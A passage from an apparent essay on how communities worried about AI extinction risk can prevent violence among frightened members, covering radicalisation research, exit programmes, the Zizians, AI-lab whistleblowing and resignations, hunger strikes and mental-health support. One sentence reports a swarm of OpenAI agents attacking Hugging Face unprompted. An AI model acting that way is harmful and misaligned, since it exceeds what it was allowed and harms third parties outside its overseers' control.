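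Her own evidence shows how weak the connection is for most people. She cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is around 100 million adults, and almost none of them became violent. Apocalyptic belief may still be dangerous when combined with something else, such as mental illness or a group that praises violence.

AI executives have issued many of the same warnings. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that in 2015 Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". AlterNet, citing a Guardian report, quotes the Canadian researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage as saying that ideologues aren't needed to radicalise people against AI because chief executives are already doing it so well.

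The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Will Be Met With Violence* puts more emphasis on the danger of despair over jobs. Executives keep announcing that their products will replace office workers and that nobody can stop this. If people conclude that they have no place in the future, they may feel they have nothing to lose. This could plausibly happen, but the suspect in the Altman case allegedly wrote about extinction, and The Algorithmic Bridge concedes that most of the violence so far has had some connection with AI safety groups. Other attackers did not need warnings about extinction or job loss to turn to violence. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, reports that anti-technology violence has risen slowly over several years, and that a man allegedly inspired by the Unabomber was arrested in Rome shortly before the Altman attack.

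*Beyond Misuse*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, puts more weight on politics. It argues that grievances about technology have tended to turn violent when people see real harm and think they have no legitimate way left to object. AI makes this worse because often no single person chose to cause the harm, so angry people blame someone visible. The article doesn't test this theory, and a few abortion opponents killed people even though they could always vote, lobby and sue. But if the theory is even partly right, Platformer has a point when it criticises OpenAI for praising democracy while lobbying against laws that would regulate it. Such lobbying could convince people that writing to their legislators is useless, and a company that says its product may end the world should avoid that.

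Experiments have not settled any of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people at a Harvard event about extinction, but measured only their beliefs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) studies which descriptions of AI risk mobilise the public, and does not cover violence. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, but they did so to study why AI had not become a more polarising political issue, and they asked about automation and its economic effects.

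The most relevant experiments come from ordinary politics. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe showed people campaign messages with or without mildly violent words such as "fight". The violent wording increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults. He measured attitudes, and very few people who approve of violence ever commit any. Still, his results suggest that violent wording can influence the people a movement should worry about most.

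This supports a distinction that Mowshowitz draws. He thinks people should feel free to say that building superintelligence will probably kill everyone, if they believe it, and to give a probability. But he wants them to stop calling developers murderers or evil, and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves. Readers can respond to a warning that "this will kill us" by supporting a law. Calling a developer a mass murderer encourages them to think about what murderers deserve. Stop AI used to accuse OpenAI of "attempted murder", and its warnings would be no less accurate without that phrase.

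Researchers could test whether warnings of extinction make people more likely to approve of violence. They could give one group a warning, another the same warning with the word "murderers" added, and a third the warning with a lawful way to act on it, then ask everyone whether they would approve of an attack and whether they would report a friend who was planning one. If the plain warning raised approval of violence by itself, campaigners would have to take Krishnan's complaint much more seriously.

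Even then, it would not follow that they should stop warning people. Yudkowsky argues that a society can't let its most unstable member decide which dangers everyone else may discuss. Silence would also help less than Krishnan hopes, because frightened people would still hear about extinction from Altman and other executives, but would hear less from those who share their fear and keep telling them not to hurt anyone.

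## Ways out: leaving, speaking up and stepping back

Frightened people are easier to restrain if they have an exit option, meaning a way to leave a group, a tactic or a job, or to step back from violence, without ruinous loss of standing, friends or purpose. Sam Kirchner had few exit options in the week he disappeared, because his work, friends and court case all came from the same small group.

### Why people leave militant groups

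The Norwegian researcher Tore Bjørgo has studied young Scandinavians who joined neo-Nazi groups and later left. He describes recruits as burning their bridges. A boy may join for company or protection rather than for the ideas. Then his old friends avoid him, he gets a police record, and militant anti-racists learn to recognize him. Before long the group supplies all his friends and his only protection. If he begins to have doubts, leaving could make him lonely, unemployable and a target for both the group and its opponents.

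Bjørgo separates what pushes people out of a group, such as exhaustion or disgust at excessive violence, from what pulls them towards another life, such as a job or a girlfriend. Altier, Leonard Boyle, Shortland and Horgan examined both in *Why They Leave* (2017), using 87 autobiographical accounts by former members of terrorist groups. Pushes played a large part more often than pulls did. The common pushes were disillusion with the group's strategy or actions, quarrels with leaders or other members, dislike of the daily work, and burnout. Fewer people left because they had stopped believing in the cause.

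People who write memoirs are unusual, and some would rather blame their comrades than admit they were wrong. But the finding fits the Family, the American arson network whose members fell out and lost heart years before the arrests. It also suggests that someone trying to talk a friend out of violence doesn't have to convince her that AI is safe. She can leave because she is tired and can't stand the others, even if she still fears extinction. Demanding that she give up that fear too would make it harder for her to leave.

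Norway set up a project called Exit in 1997 to help people leave the far right, and Sweden and Germany soon had their own versions. Staff typically help with things such as housing, work and personal safety, and keep talking to the person for months. Exit-Germany has reported that only about 3% of the people it helped went back. This is weaker evidence of success than it seems, because people usually approach such a programme when they already want to leave, and nobody knows how many would have managed it alone.

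*Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (Webber and colleagues, 2018), a study from Sri Lanka, has a better comparison. It looked at detained members of the Tamil Tigers who went through a full rehabilitation programme, including job training, and at others who got a minimal version. Extreme attitudes declined more among those in the full programme. However, the army had already destroyed the Tigers, so there was no group to go back to, and detainees had an obvious reason to give reassuring answers. So there is some evidence that practical help makes it easier to leave a militant group, but hardly any about people who attack alone.

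### The Zizians

The Zizians, a small group that formed around the blogger Ziz LaSota, ruined nearly all their relationships with people outside the group. LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in about 2016, worried that AI would destroy the world, and joined the rationalists, a community interested in clear reasoning and the dangers of AI. LaSota fell out with friends and came to believe that the community's main organisations were corrupt and mistreated transgender women. In November 2019, LaSota and three others in masks and robes blocked the way into a retreat centre where the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, was holding a reunion. Sheriff's deputies arrested all four, and the community shut them out.

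Several of them later lived in trucks on land in Vallejo, California. The owner, an elderly man named Curtis Lind, tried to evict them over unpaid rent. In November 2022 tenants allegedly stabbed him, and he shot and killed one of them, Emma Borhanian. At the end of that year somebody killed Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of one of LaSota's associates, at their home in Pennsylvania. In January 2025 an attacker stabbed Lind to death in Vallejo. Three days later a Border Patrol agent, David Maland, and a member of the group, Ophelia Bauckholt, died in a shootout in Vermont.

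Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder with murdering Lind and Teresa Youngblut with murdering Maland, and said they would seek the death penalty for Youngblut. Both pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors also charged two of the Vallejo tenants over the 2022 attack. Police arrested LaSota in Maryland in February 2025. LaSota faced weapons charges but none for a killing. By the end of 2025 no jury had reached a verdict on any of the deaths, and prosecutors had charged nobody with murdering the Zajkos.

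People who knew the group disagree about how much beliefs about AI explain what happened. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, told NBC News that expecting AI to bring either utopia or everyone's death is already partway to a doomsday cult. The dead, however, were a landlord, a couple at home, a border agent and two of the group's own members, none of whom was building AI. The group also had doctrines that most rationalists found bizarre or repellent. Its members regarded eating meat as an atrocity and thought the two halves of a person's brain could be separate people, one good and one evil. They interpreted a theory of rational choice to mean that one should never give in to a threat.

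The last doctrine seems more relevant than AI to a fight with a landlord or a traffic stop. Fear of AI probably explains how some of these people met, and it may have made ordinary quarrels feel enormously important, but it doesn't explain the choice of victims. Isolation is a more plausible explanation, because by 2022 hardly anybody outside the group could tell them their ideas were crazy.

The rationalists could not reasonably have kept inviting people who had barricaded one of their events, and that group had largely withdrawn from them before the arrests. No one can know whether a few continuing friendships would have helped. But keeping one or two people in touch with somebody after a ban takes little effort, and Stop AI tried to do this with Kirchner.

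### Exit and voice inside the companies

Employees of AI companies have other ways out. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave ("exit") or complain and try to change it ("voice"). A credible threat to leave makes a complaint more powerful, but if the people who care most leave first, there may be nobody left to complain. Hirschman was troubled by American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government, where their superiors listened politely and ignored their objections.

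The choice matters here because an engineer who expects extinction could do far more damage than a demonstrator by sabotaging a system or leaking it. She could also resign on her own, but that would withdraw only her own work.

For a time, leaving OpenAI and speaking freely was very expensive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on these agreements.

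That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing such promises, to set up anonymous ways to report dangers, and not to retaliate against people who went public after those channels had failed. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but most of what they feared was legal.

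California dealt with part of this problem in SB 53, in force since January 2026. The law protects an employee who speaks up if she has reasonable cause to believe that her company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. She doesn't have to show that the company broke a law. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it what they are doing about the report.

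The law mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage these risks, so an engineer who trains models might not qualify. It protects reports to managers and the authorities, but not to newspapers. Even a protected employee may struggle to prove why she lost her job. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Her former colleagues cannot tell who is right, and some will presumably decide to keep quiet.

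### A petition the boss also signed

In July 2026, 1,171 people at leading AI companies spoke up together by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research may soon speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. This was a milder request than the call for a slowdown that the statement is often described as.

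This was an odd protest, since the signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. They were addressing Washington more than their own management. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the complaints that followed, including that the industry was asking the government to stop work that the industry could in theory stop itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual answer. No company thinks it can slow down alone, because a rival would overtake it.

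Both points are fair, but a signature that requires no sacrifice can still be useful. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge, so that everyone can see that everyone else is worried too. A frightened employee can also see that more than a thousand colleagues share some of her fear, which makes her less likely to conclude that she is the only person willing to act.

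### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested.

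*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the researcher thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also said that private companies should not be making this decision by themselves.

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. He replied publicly that Coxon was right, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence. Hirschman worried that exit would weaken voice, but here Coxon's exit seems to have prompted Hubinger to speak up. Hubinger's remark was the more damaging of the two because he stayed at Anthropic and so could not be dismissed as a former employee with a grudge.

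By 12 September, Amodei had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for slower progress, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reported that OpenAI would also delay selling shares to the public. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It also reports that on 29 September AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, who had called the warnings a "hoax" earlier that month.

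### How much did dissent change?

Much of this was already under way before Coxon resigned. OpenAI had said in August that it would slow work on its newest model over cybersecurity concerns. Two days before the resignation, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Amodei gives two reasons for his own change of mind: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He does not list the resignation as a reason. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, thought the essay was not necessarily a direct response to Coxon.

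Coxon's clearest effect was to draw attention. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), his letter united three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. But by the end of September, Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The petition's influence is easier to see in the companies, because Amodei took his essay's title and main idea from it and linked to it.

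The most useful change may be Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators continuing access, like that of employees, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. If this works, the public will depend less on someone being willing to give up a fortune. But companies can restrict such access. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, complained that OpenAI had let the evaluation group METR investigate only one of several incidents, with six days on site.

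Kokotajlo told senators that the three executives "haven't meaningfully paced the frontier yet". He proposed checking whether measured progress towards automating AI research slows at OpenAI and Anthropic, which is a better test than counting pledges. Judged by actions rather than pledges, his own refusal to sign in 2024 remains the dissent with the best-documented result, since OpenAI gave up a specific practice after the publicity that followed. The later protests changed what executives say, but at the end of September it was too early to tell whether they had changed the pace of development.

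The later careers of people who left may matter as much for restraint, because they show employees in despair that people who resign still have work to do and an audience. Kokotajlo now runs a small research group and testifies to Congress. He and Coxon were due at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

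The council was also considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of any fine an AI company pays for a violation they reported. This could make up for lost shares, but only when the company has broken the law, which is the same limit the 2024 signatories complained about. Letting people keep a proportionate share of their stock when they leave early would plausibly help someone in Coxon's position more, but no study has tested this.

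### What can everybody else do?

Most people who fear AI don't have a job in AI to resign from. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the attack on Altman's home may have been a foreseeable result of how the field developed. For years a small technical community preferred closed meetings and long blog posts to public campaigning. It then told everyone that they might die, without first building a movement that could turn their fear into political action. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

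John Sherman, the podcast host who had appealed to Kirchner, told Transformer that the task is persuading people "that they can make a difference". He and others want to recruit parents worried about their children, workers afraid for their jobs and people who live near data centres. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, disagrees because he fears that such a broad movement would drop extinction first and lose the credibility that experts now have. His fear is reasonable, since extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in one poll.

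Whichever of them is right about policy, the claim about violence is plausible but unproven. The suspect in the Altman case had already found PauseAI. A broader movement could also bring in people who are less shocked by violence, like the many outsiders Transformer found cheering the attack online.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, hired Sherman to speak to the public. It parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he called burning down the laboratories the "proper reaction" to the AI race. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the work down. Organisations that want to reach ordinary people should do so, but they need to train their speakers as carefully as the Clamshell Alliance trained its marchers.

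### When companies fight the law

Platformer argues that people are much less likely to turn violent if they think they can control AI companies through votes and laws. It accused OpenAI of praising democracy while fighting regulation. OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed. It also had a subpoena delivered to the home of a campaigner for SB 53, as part of an inquiry into whether Musk was behind its critics, and backed an Illinois bill that would have limited its liability for serious harm.

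Some evidence supports the general idea. Busher and colleagues observe that some militants argue for milder tactics when they see political opportunities opening, and some say only violence is left when opportunities close. The farmers at Wyhl went home once construction had stopped and they could take their case to court. But these are case histories, and opponents of abortion committed murders while every democratic route was open to them. An open route probably restrains people who are still weighing their options but does little to restrain those who have made up their minds.

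Companies are entitled to lobby, and legislators are right to hear objections to a badly drafted bill. The subpoena is harder to excuse, whatever its legal merits, because campaigners learned from it that lawful work could bring an officer to their door. The industry's political spending may discourage them too. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI campaign funds, has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer.

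Local government may be the most promising place for a worried resident to start. The New York City Council got OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to send representatives to its hearing after warning that it could subpoena them, and it did subpoena SpaceX's AI unit. A council can't stop a company in another state from building superintelligence, but residents can attend a hearing and watch executives answer questions, as Harvard's biologists had to do in Cambridge in 1976.

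### Hunger strikes

Some people want to do something more drastic without hurting anyone else. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to stop releasing new frontier models if the other leading companies also stopped. Trazzi ended his hunger strike for medical reasons after about a week. Sheremet's lasted just over two weeks and Reichstadter's lasted 30 days.

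No company agreed to the strikers' demands at the time. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* has since listed Hassabis among the leaders who publicly support being able to slow down, but there is no evidence that the strike influenced Hassabis.

A hunger strike is dangerous, though it can look like an ideal outlet because it demands sacrifice and threatens nobody else. The ten Irish republicans who starved to death in 1981 survived for between 46 and 73 days, and Reichstadter's strike lasted well over half as long as the shortest of theirs. A death could also lead others to seek revenge, as the Animal Rights Militia threatened to do while Barry Horne was on hunger strike in prison. And someone already in despair may be drawn to a hunger strike for reasons that have little to do with politics.

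A group shouldn't organise a hunger strike as an outlet for its members' alarm. If a member insists, friends can ask her to agree on an end date beforehand and to see a doctor who has no stake in the campaign. The World Medical Association's rules for doctors treating hunger strikers call for a private conversation to find out whether the person is acting freely, which her fellow activists are badly placed to judge. Trazzi found a better option when he organised the March 2026 protest outside Anthropic, where he made much the same demand without anyone having to fast.

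### Rest and treatment

There is modest evidence that acting with others helps people bear this kind of fear. Schwartz, Benoit, Clayton and colleagues surveyed 284 American students for *Climate change anxiety and mental health* (2022). Students whose climate anxiety interfered with their lives tended to report more symptoms of depression, but the link was weaker among those who took part in collective action. It was no weaker among those who took individual action, such as recycling. The students were surveyed only once, so those who were less depressed may simply have been more able to go to meetings. The survey also did not measure violence.

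The evidence for psychiatric treatment is much stronger. Fazel and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2014) followed more than 80,000 Swedish patients who had been prescribed antipsychotics or mood stabilisers. Violent crime was 45% lower while patients were on antipsychotics than while the same patients were off them. Comparing people with themselves rules out many other explanations, though patients may be more likely to take their medicine in calmer periods. The crimes were ordinary assaults and threats, and most people with a psychosis never hurt anyone.

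This matters for AI groups because mental illness may have played a part in both the Kirchner and Altman cases. Activists can't diagnose or treat anyone, but they can learn a few signs of trouble, such as not sleeping for days or believing oneself chosen for a mission, and find out in advance which local clinic or crisis team will see someone quickly. Offering to go with the person to the appointment may help more than giving them a phone number.

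Rest has much less research behind it. Burnout is one of the reasons people gave for leaving terrorist groups, so exhaustion doesn't necessarily make anyone violent, and no study shows that time off prevents attacks. Offering it is still sensible, because it is easy to provide and a tired person who is allowed a month away can come back without having to explain herself. But it works only if the others mean it. If an organiser tells a volunteer to take a break and then reminds her that everyone may be dead in two years, she may feel she has to keep working.
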